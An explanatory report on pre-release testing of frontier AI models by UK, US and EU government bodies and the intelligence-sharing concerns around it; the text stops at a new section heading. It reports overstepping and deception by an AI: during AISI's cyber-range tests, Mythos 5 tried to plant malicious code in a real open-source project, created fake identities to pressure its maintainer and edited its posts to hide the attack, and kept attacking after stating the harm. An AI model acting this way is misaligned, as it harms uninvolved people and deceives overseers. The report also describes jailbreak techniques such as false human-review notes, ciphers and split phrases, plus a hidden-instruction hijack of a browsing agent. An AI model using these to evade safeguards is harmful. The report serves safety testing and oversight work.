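# Testing of frontier AI models by foreign governments before release, and concerns about intelligence sharing

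## Who tests frontier models before release, and what they are given

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model by an outside body before the developer releases it, whether to the public or to a few selected customers. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to do this. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and on the most serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Several governments outside the United States want to test these models, although most of the companies that build them are American.

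If a US developer lets the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, test a model before release, skilled attackers will look for flaws while there is still time to fix them. But the developer will also give a foreign state an early look at a product that may be good at breaking into computer networks, and will have little means of tracking the results once British officials have them. The US government may also object. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading US developers, to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By then Anthropic had released one model, Mythos 5.1, to a set of US organisations without giving it to the British.

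Whether a developer should say yes depends a good deal on which body is asking and what exactly it wants.

### The testing bodies

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and a later government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. It has no regulatory power, so developers can legally turn it down. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this voluntary system in August 2026 but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

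AISI works close to several intelligence agencies but is not one itself. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement by Peter Kyle, the minister who renamed AISI, lists its partners as the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, "the national security community" and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI was to build on the expertise of the NCSC, which is a branch of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on the same day, Kyle (2025) added that AISI's scientists work with the defence laboratory to assess what advanced AI can do in scientific fields with both civil and military uses.

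The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile, found that AISI had drawn some of its staff from the intelligence agencies, and that its interim director at the time, Adam Beaumont, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ. Henry de Zoete has since become director. AISI publishes research but shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies. The government will not say which models it has. Asked about the newest systems from four US developers, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the government gives no running commentary on testing.

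The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It has much less funding than AISI, with about $10 million for 2026. CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and have since updated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

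CAISI's link to intelligence is more explicit than AISI's. It chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, a group of agencies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the Defense Department with its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisers list distributing findings to the national security community "for use in their mission space" as one of the taskforce's goals. They also list AISI as a partner of CAISI. That partnership follows from a 2024 agreement to test models jointly and share access to them, described in the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing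 the UK and US AISI partnership*.

Since June 2026, the NSA has also had a separate role under the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order calls for a classified process to measure AI models' hacking ability, and makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The scheme is voluntary, and under the order's terms it may not be read as a basis for compulsory licensing.

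The NSA evaluates these models and also wants to use them. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wants access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already trying out a version of Mythos, both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Foreign customers of American developers could therefore raise much the same concern about American testing as American officials raise about British testing.

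The EU AI Office, one of two relevant EU bodies, is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It is the only tester in this group whose access to models is backed by law. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026, and a Commission spokesperson had said beforehand that it would use them to get access to Mythos if needed, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. But the Commission does not expect the evaluation capacity that will support the office to start work until 2027.

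ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises and coordinates, and it depends on a developer's goodwill for access. Anthropic decided around the end of May 2026 to admit it to Project Glasswing, the company's programme for selected organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Testing began about three months later. Neither EU body is an intelligence service, and the EU has no equivalent of the NSA or GCHQ because its treaties leave national security to the member states. The member states do have such services, and Spain runs its national centre for government cybersecurity from inside its intelligence agency.

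### From ordinary queries to weights

Evaluation access is whatever a developer gives a tester, and in news reports the word "access" can refer to very different arrangements. Defense One pointed out that Kosiba's remark about "all the models" could refer to a service on the company's own computers or to a copy inside a government network. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, includes a matrix of types of access and the risks they carry. The ranking below runs from least to most sensitive, but it is only rough, because a single page on a new training method could be more useful to a rival than weeks of using the model.

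A tester with ordinary query access types requests and reads the answers, as any customer will after launch. This is enough to measure many abilities and to attack the safeguards. According to a profile in The Star, AISI staff got a recipe for anthrax out of one chatbot by sending it thousands of automated prompts, and needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. A spy who obtained logs of these tests would know how good the model is before the developer's competitors do, and would have a set of jailbreaks, prompts that defeat the safeguards and work until the company fixes the weakness. A thief with enough answers could use them for distillation, training a cheaper model to imitate a better one. CAISI is preparing guidelines to help developers prevent this.

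A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write an excellent one. Testers need to know whether it can, because some users will find a way around the refusal. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Such a version can be more useful to an intelligence agency than any report about it. If it can find unknown flaws in widely used software for a tester, it can also find them for intelligence officers in the same government, who could use the unpatched flaws to break into networks.

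Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. A tester who can read the full text may see how the model arrived at a dangerous answer, or whether it had noticed that it was being tested, which AISI studies. The text may be incomplete, because a model can work some things out without writing them down. A competitor would also want the full text, because a model trained to imitate another learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone.

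Testers may also receive internal documents, which can describe the filters that screen requests, the company's own test results, or the way it trained the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards for one set of evaluations. It is unclear how much more companies share. AISI says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but the New York Times profile says its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. These accounts could both be true if companies explain their safeguards but not their training methods, which would be a sensible limit. A description of a filter lets a tester probe it efficiently, but it also lets an attacker evade it. Details of the training methods would help a rival build its own model.

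Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the tester chooses. It shows how much dangerous ability a determined person could bring out with modest effort, and whether the safeguards survive. If the developer runs the training on its own machines, the weights never leave, but the tester still ends up with a model trained for a purpose it chose, which for an intelligence agency might not be safety testing. Fine-tuning can also expose a government's secrets, because the developer may see the training examples. A government testing for knowledge of nuclear weapons, for example, can't safely show a company the correct answers. This is presumably one reason CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments.

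The last thing a tester can be given is the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. With them, a tester can study the model's internal workings directly and work without the developer watching. But anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer, remove its safeguards and make copies that nobody can recall. Developers of closed models very rarely share their weights. Some other companies publish theirs for anyone to download, and the White House has told developers that its testing programme excludes these open-weight models.

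### Before release, after partner release, after public release

A government can test a model at three points, which reports often conflate. The first is before any release, when only the company and its chosen testers have the model. A bad result at this point can still delay the launch or lead the company to change the safeguards. Testers' knowledge of the model is also most exclusive then, and so most useful to a spy.

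Release to selected partners counts as release, even though the public still cannot use the model. Mythos 5.1 went to approved partners in Project Glasswing on 1 September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first major model withheld from AISI before launch. If AISI had received it a week later, the test could have been thorough and useful, but it would not have been pre-deployment testing, because outside organisations were already running the model. ENISA's testing also came after release to partners. It was testing Mythos 5 in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, when partners elsewhere already had Mythos 5.1. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* noted that ENISA did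 not have access to the newer version.

The difference matters in practice in Washington because the 30-day period in the June executive order ends when a model is released to partners. A developer that followed the scheme would show its model to US agencies before any foreign partner had it, even if the public launch were months away.

After a model's public release, a tester can often test it without the developer's consent. CAISI has evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way and published the results. Budd (2026), a US senator, praised this work in a letter urging the White House to let CAISI continue publishing. Once a model is public, the fact that it is being tested reveals little. Special access can still reveal a lot, because a version without safeguards is as sensitive after release as before.

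### Five Eyes and originator control

Much of the concern about where British test results might be sent involves the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War. In March 1946 the US and Britain signed a secret pact on communications intelligence, the UKUSA Agreement. Canada joined it in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The NSA and GCHQ released the early texts only in 2010.

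Under the 1946 text, the two sides exchange intercepted foreign messages, codebreaking results, translations, and information about the equipment and habits of the people they listen to. They share this material by default, with some exceptions. Cooperation has since spread well beyond intercepts, and the five countries' cybersecurity agencies now regularly issue joint warnings about hackers and software flaws.

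None of this obliges a science ministry to share its test results on a company's chatbot. The agreement covers intelligence on foreign communications, so a test result would first have to reach an intelligence agency some other way. One plausible path starts with AISI finding that an unreleased model can break into a common type of router and warning the NCSC, as it probably should. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which has established channels to the NSA and to its counterparts in Ottawa, Canberra and Wellington.

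Under originator control, a country that receives intelligence may not pass it on without the consent of the state that supplied it. If GCHQ sends a report to Canada, Canada may not show it to France unless Britain agrees. States mostly follow the rule because one that breaks it can expect to receive less intelligence in future. The assurance that recipients will follow it also makes states willing to share more.

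Originator control protects states, however, not developers. When AISI reports a finding about an American model, Britain is the originator and decides which allies may see it. The rule gives neither the developer nor the US government a say in that decision. Any say the developer has comes from the terms it agreed with AISI before the test began.

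## The case for letting allied governments test

Anthropic and OpenAI began giving the UK's AISI unreleased models in 2024, although no British law required it, and both companies later wrote that the arrangement had made their products more secure. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says frontier AI development must happen "in close collaboration with allied governments" because those governments have expertise in machine learning, national security and measurement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published the same day, also stresses governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and attackers' methods. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers secure their systems.

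Britain has a stake in American models because they are on sale there and somebody could use one to break into a British hospital's network. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, called safe AI development "a shared global issue" in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. But this only gives Britain a reason to want the results of a test, not to run the test itself, since CAISI could do that and send London a report.

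Supporters of allied testing therefore need to show that British testers would find something CAISI wouldn't, or that the British government can't rely on receiving CAISI's report. They have some grounds for both. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* acknowledged that the two countries have different ideas of acceptable use, so each government may look for different failures. Skilled testers are scarce, and AISI has several times CAISI's budget, although CAISI can borrow specialists from other US agencies. Allies also want time to prepare their defences. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI tracks the hacking ability of models partly to help governments prepare, and the NCSC then advises businesses. A US report might arrive too late for that, or the US government might decide not to send one.

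### The agreements of 2023 and 2024

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Leading developers and a group of governments, including those of the United States and Britain, agreed there to work together on testing new models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary and not legally binding.

The two governments followed it up in April 2024 with a memorandum of understanding, which Donelan signed with Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary. According to the US Department of Commerce, the two institutes would develop tests together, align their scientific methods, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and explore exchanging staff. The two countries also promised to share technical research and "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models. The AI Safety Institute listed sharing model access among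 the terms, but the American press release does not mention it, and neither text explains whether a developer has to agree before one institute lets the other use its access.

AISI tested Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024 and gave the results to its American counterpart, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*. So within three months, a foreign evaluator was sharing results under the memorandum with the developer's home government. However, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred from Anthropic's wording that AISI had only shallow access, and warned that a tester with such access could miss dangerous abilities that users would later bring out with more time and better techniques.

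CAISI was to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release, under agreements signed in August 2024. It also planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration" with AISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Companies that signed with the American institute could therefore expect British officials to help with the feedback.

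### The joint tests of late 2024

That autumn, the two institutes tested two models together before their release. Anthropic released the first, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October, and OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on method and on interpreting the results. The tests of both models covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet tests also covered safeguards.

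The technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes how staff tested the model. They first tried each evaluation on a practice set of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in the set-up that might have held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and software environment and ran the full set. In many tasks the model worked as an agent, able to run commands and use software tools over many steps to reach a goal.

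The testers compared Sonnet with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with the same two OpenAI models and with both versions of Sonnet. The table gives the main published scores, each next to the best comparison model's score.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
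| UK: "apprentice"-level cyber challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the third row, 100% is the largest improvement humans had achieved. The British cyber challenges came from a set of 47, 32 of which were private.

The two cyber rows show opposite results for both models. Sonnet did slightly worse than the best comparison model on the American challenges but better on the British ones, and the reverse was true of o1. Some of this is noise, since the gap between 32.5% and 35% on 40 challenges is a single challenge, and NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The American result for o1 also owed a good deal to three cryptography challenges that none of the other models had solved. Somebody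 who saw only the American score might have concluded that o1 was clearly better at hacking than the other models, and the British score gave a useful reason to doubt that.

This is probably the best published example of one institute's result qualifying the other's. It doesn't quite show that the second tester had to be a foreign government, since CAISI could have run a second set of challenges itself. But AISI had a private set, and someone has to write those. Private challenges are a better check because a model may have been trained on public ones and their solutions.

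The institutes divided the rest of the work unevenly. AISI did not publish its biology findings on either model, so outsiders can't compare them with the American ones. CAISI tested Sonnet's safeguards with public jailbreaks and AISI used a mix of public and private ones, and both routinely got past the safeguards. Anthropic could presumably have learned what CAISI found by trying the public jailbreaks itself. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that specialists from the NSA and CISA helped CAISI with the cyber tests of o1, and that others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

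The institutes gave their findings to the companies before each launch. The public waited four weeks for the Sonnet results and about two for the o1 results, which OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned but did not include. The NIST summaries record no change by either company as a result. The testers called their findings preliminary, and in the Sonnet report they warned readers not to take them as a sign of whether the model was safe to release. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so they had to adapt their software to work around this.

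### Flaws found and fixed in 2025

By 2025 the work looked more like a long security review than an exam, and the evidence of practical benefit is much better than for earlier testing. OpenAI's account is the more useful one because it separates what each institute did.

In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which came out in July and August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week.

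AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports this way. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained classifiers, the smaller models that screen for harmful content. AISI also found faulty settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system, and OpenAI corrected them. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and raised many alarms. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that there were enough alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished developing the jailbreak.

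OpenAI admitted that some of these failures would have been much harder to find without AISI's special access. Criminals might never have found them. OpenAI had also put more than 5,000 hours into other testing of its biological safeguards, but it did not report whether any of the other testers found the same flaws.

CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and operate a computer for its user. It found two new vulnerabilities that at first seemed harmless, then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent through hidden instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This was a considerable success for government testing, but it was achieved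 by OpenAI's home government, which tested the released product after early access had helped it understand the system.

Anthropic's account covers a similar range of attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, which try to detect and block jailbreaks. Government testers got past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the text. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers, split forbidden phrases into innocent-looking pieces, and built an automated system that turned weak attacks into stronger ones. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability. Anthropic had given the testers models with and without protections, details of how the safeguards worked, and live access to its classifiers' scores.

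Anthropic credited these findings to CAISI and AISI together, which makes the British contribution hard to judge. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described them as the result of CAISI's research, done in partnership with AISI. This is good evidence that government testers helped Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that testing by a second government was necessary. Even the first conclusion depends on accepting the word of a company with reason to please both governments.

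### AISI and the Mythos models

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, gave allied governments a stronger reason to want access. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities so dangerous that it restricted access to selected partners, and some sceptics suspected exaggeration. Most outsiders had no way to check whether the sceptics were right.

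UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete a challenge at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

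AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before. With only ten attempts at each range, some of the improvement may be luck, but a test of an early version can understate the abilities of the model a company eventually releases. Both ranges were easier than many real networks, since they had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

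Outside researchers have relied heavily on this work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, calls the evaluations by CAISI and AISI the most informative available, and notes that external researchers had no access to Mythos. It also reports that US government evaluations put Mythos Preview well ahead of the best public models. So the US government would have known about the jump in hacking ability without British help. But AISI, which doesn't sell the model, gave everyone else a detailed public account.

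The British government also got information it could act on. In its analysis of open-weight models, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable one it had tested on cyber tasks, performed like closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap holds, a government that sees a dangerous ability in a restricted American model has perhaps half a year before anyone can download something similar. Testing before launch adds a few weeks of warning, which is useful but small by comparison. Getting access at all matters more, because a model restricted to selected partners may otherwise never reach the ally's testers.

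Anthropic gave AISI early versions of Mythos 5 before its release to partners in June 2026 and let it choose what to test. AISI concluded that the model was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 finished the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts but did not complete "Cooling Tower". It reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model on "Doing Life", a new range with antivirus software on every machine and some other basic defences. No model has finished that range.

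Anthropic would have known most of this anyway. Its own tests put Mythos 5 modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. On one benchmark, Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of known software flaws, against 83.1% for the older model. But Anthropic's four tests in the same part of the card all concern finding or exploiting flaws in individual programs. The evidence on whether Mythos 5 could work its way through a whole network came from AISI. AISI also tested the model's safeguards and behaviour, and whether people could monitor it by reading its reasoning. According to the card, Anthropic uses such outside results in its risk assessments and launch decisions. That is a description of general policy, however, so it is unclear how much weight AISI's findings carried in this case.

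### A finding that was also an accident

AISI made its most striking discovery about Mythos 5 after the model's release to partners. In late July 2026, its staff were comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. They had left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the real internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

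In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI's own monitoring detected the unusual traffic afterward.

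AISI found an important failing in a model that partners were already using, but exposed strangers to it in the process. Each additional tester with an unguarded model adds another place where this can happen. However, the developers' own record was hardly better. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that both companies had disclosed within the previous month that their models had hacked real organisations or websites during safety tests. Anthropic reported that in one of its cases, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic therefore knew of this kind of behaviour without AISI's help.

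AISI later investigated the incident by returning to the point just before the attack and letting the model continue, this time in a simulation with no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). The researchers edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

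Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. The comparison covered seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and six of them frequently attacked in situations where they would answer, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seven included Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld from AISI before its release. AISI could read the models' full reasoning and run them without cyber safeguards. A developer would not normally have that access to a competitor's models, so this comparison is a better argument for outside testing than the original discovery. CAISI has agreements with the same companies and could in principle have done the same work.

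The investigation is also one example of how a developer and a foreign government can share sensitive evidence. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side would see the complete transcripts and a larger group would see redacted ones. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, a research non-profit, for an independent review.

It is hard to tell how much this made the next model safer. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from about 80% with Mythos 5. But Anthropic also had its own incidents to learn from, and it released Mythos 5.1 about a month after AISI disclosed the attack.

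### How much the second government adds

No published study isolates what testing by a second government adds. Measuring it would require giving CAISI and AISI the same version of a model for the same length of time, keeping them from sharing findings, and counting the serious flaws that only one of them found. The joint tests of 2024 came fairly close to this design, but the published results are mostly scores, which can't show whether the two institutes found the same weaknesses.

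The case therefore has to rest on individual findings, some of which are much stronger evidence than others. The developer or CAISI would have learned about the Mythos models' hacking ability anyway. The 2025 vulnerability reports are better evidence of AISI's value, because OpenAI credited AISI with them and made specific fixes. CAISI was working on a different product risk for OpenAI at the time, so without AISI the company would have had to find another team to test its biological safeguards or do without one. This supports the argument that expertise is scarce more than the argument that one government checks the other's results.

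Governments have specialists in weapons and state-backed hacking whom a non-profit would struggle to hire, and Anthropic and OpenAI both gave this expertise as a reason for working with governments. A sceptic could still argue that the second team need not belong to a government. METR, a non-profit, also examined Mythos 5 before its release, and its findings on the model's ability to automate AI research agreed with Anthropic's. Using a non-profit that doesn't work alongside an intelligence agency would also remove part of the problem with AISI.

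AISI is not a regulator, so the developer decides what to do about its findings and can withdraw its access at any time, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. The fixes of 2025 happened because two companies wanted them. Keeping control of the launch makes it easier for a developer to agree to testing, but the public benefit then depends on its willingness to act.

Any delay from testing is even less well documented. The two accounts from September 2025 describe the effort involved. For example, OpenAI built special configurations for the testers, and Anthropic kept up daily contact during critical phases. But neither account specifies how many days AISI's work added to any launch. The report on the Sonnet test mentions only a "limited period" of access and notes that a longer one would have allowed firmer conclusions. Accidents can also cause delays. Anthropic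 paused some external cyber evaluations after the July incident, according to Ticong.

Some of the benefit doesn't depend on testing before launch. OpenAI found that continuing collaboration goes deeper and is worth more than a single evaluation before release, and several of the flaws that both companies described were found in products already released. A developer that shows AISI a model a month late may therefore lose less than one that stops working with it. But for a model as capable as Mythos 5, missing the chance to fix a serious flaw before launch could matter a great deal.

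The extra delay also depends on the order of testing. In 2024 AISI and CAISI tested during the same pre-release period, so the second government may have added few days. If AISI must wait for US agencies to finish, its testing time is added to theirs, and a developer in a hurry has a much stronger reason to skip AISI's tests.

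## The case for letting the home government test first

An AI model that can find unknown flaws in common software threatens every network that runs that software, including the US government's. If American agencies get the model before anyone else, they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before more people learn what it can do. According to Stan, a senior US official gave Politico roughly this reason in September 2026 for wanting American agencies to review new models before partners receive them. The official also cited the developers' nationality, saying "they're American companies."

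The security argument is strong for models that are good at hacking, because attacks with them are now fast and cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes a run in which an OpenAI model broke into a simulated company network in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. The network's designers had followed many of the usual recommendations for cyber defence and had not planted a way in. A large government department may need weeks to install an important software update, and during that time each additional group with the model could misuse it or let its findings leak.

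US agencies also have knowledge that foreign testers lack, such as which systems the military depends on, and they can run the model against copies of those systems. And if two governments ask a company for incompatible changes to a product, the company has to know whose request comes first. Its own government has the better claim, because American voters can punish that government for misusing its influence.

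However, this argument is about hacking. Finding that a model gives dangerous advice on handling a biological virus, or that it deceives its users, doesn't reveal weaknesses in the Pentagon's network. A developer could let a foreign tester start early on biology and deception with a version that still refuses to help with cyberattacks.

The argument also justifies only a limited head start, because most of the flaws will be in commercial software that allies use too. If US agencies report a flaw to the software's maker, the fix protects British hospitals as well as American ones, but if they keep it secret, Britain stays exposed for as long as its own testers have to wait.

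Shutting out British testers would also do little for American security if a hostile state could steal the model from its developer. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies could not prevent such a theft (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). That risk makes it more urgent for American agencies to start patching, but also for the British.

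### Suspicion of foreign regulators

The argument from nationality draws on an older suspicion that foreign governments want to control American AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, complained in a 2024 letter to the attorney general about foreign influence on US AI policy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described CAISI's renaming in June 2025 as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware. CAISI's new mandate included guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. Axios reported that CAISI has since renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's directives and President Trump's AI action plan.

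Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web adds that, on this view, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less.

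These complaints fit the EU AI Office better than AISI, which can't fine a developer or block a launch. AISI influences American products, as OpenAI's fixes in 2025 showed, but only when the company agrees with it. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, made nearly the opposite complaint, that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth", and this is closer to AISI's actual legal position.

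American testers also have to be ready if companies are to answer to them first, and CAISI had a difficult year. Its director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials thought the June executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. The NSA can supply plenty of hacking expertise, so the American review may be very good on that subject. It is less clear that the US government has enough people to test everything else quickly, and a slow review would keep allies waiting.

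### From early access to approved customers

In May 2026, before the White House had settled on a process, some officials wanted to give the government first access to new models but not the power to block their release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes this to The New York Times. The June executive order largely followed that design. Its preview period was reportedly cut from 90 days to 30 after companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the threshold for covered models is classified, so outsiders can't tell which models qualify.

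The government soon went further than the order. Also in June, OpenAI temporarily limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to select government-approved customers at the administration's request (Newsday, 2026). About two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export rules to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a July CNBC report that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. One of CNBC's two anonymous sources said that a new White House programme, Gold Eagle, would decide which companies could use new models. The White House describes Gold Eagle as a clearing house for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and called companies' participation voluntary.

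The denial doesn't quite contradict the report, because approving a list of customers is different from approving a release. OpenAI had also said publicly in June that its first customers needed government approval, so the government had approved customers at least once. A company may be legally free to refuse such a request, but after the June restrictions it would have good reason to worry about the consequences.

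Outsiders have few ways to check how the process works. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the White House framework for AI security is open only to participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the institute, warned that the public would not know if companies were building dangerous capabilities that governments then used. CAISI's freedom to publish has been in doubt since June. An ally that waits for the American review therefore can't count on reading the results.

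### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

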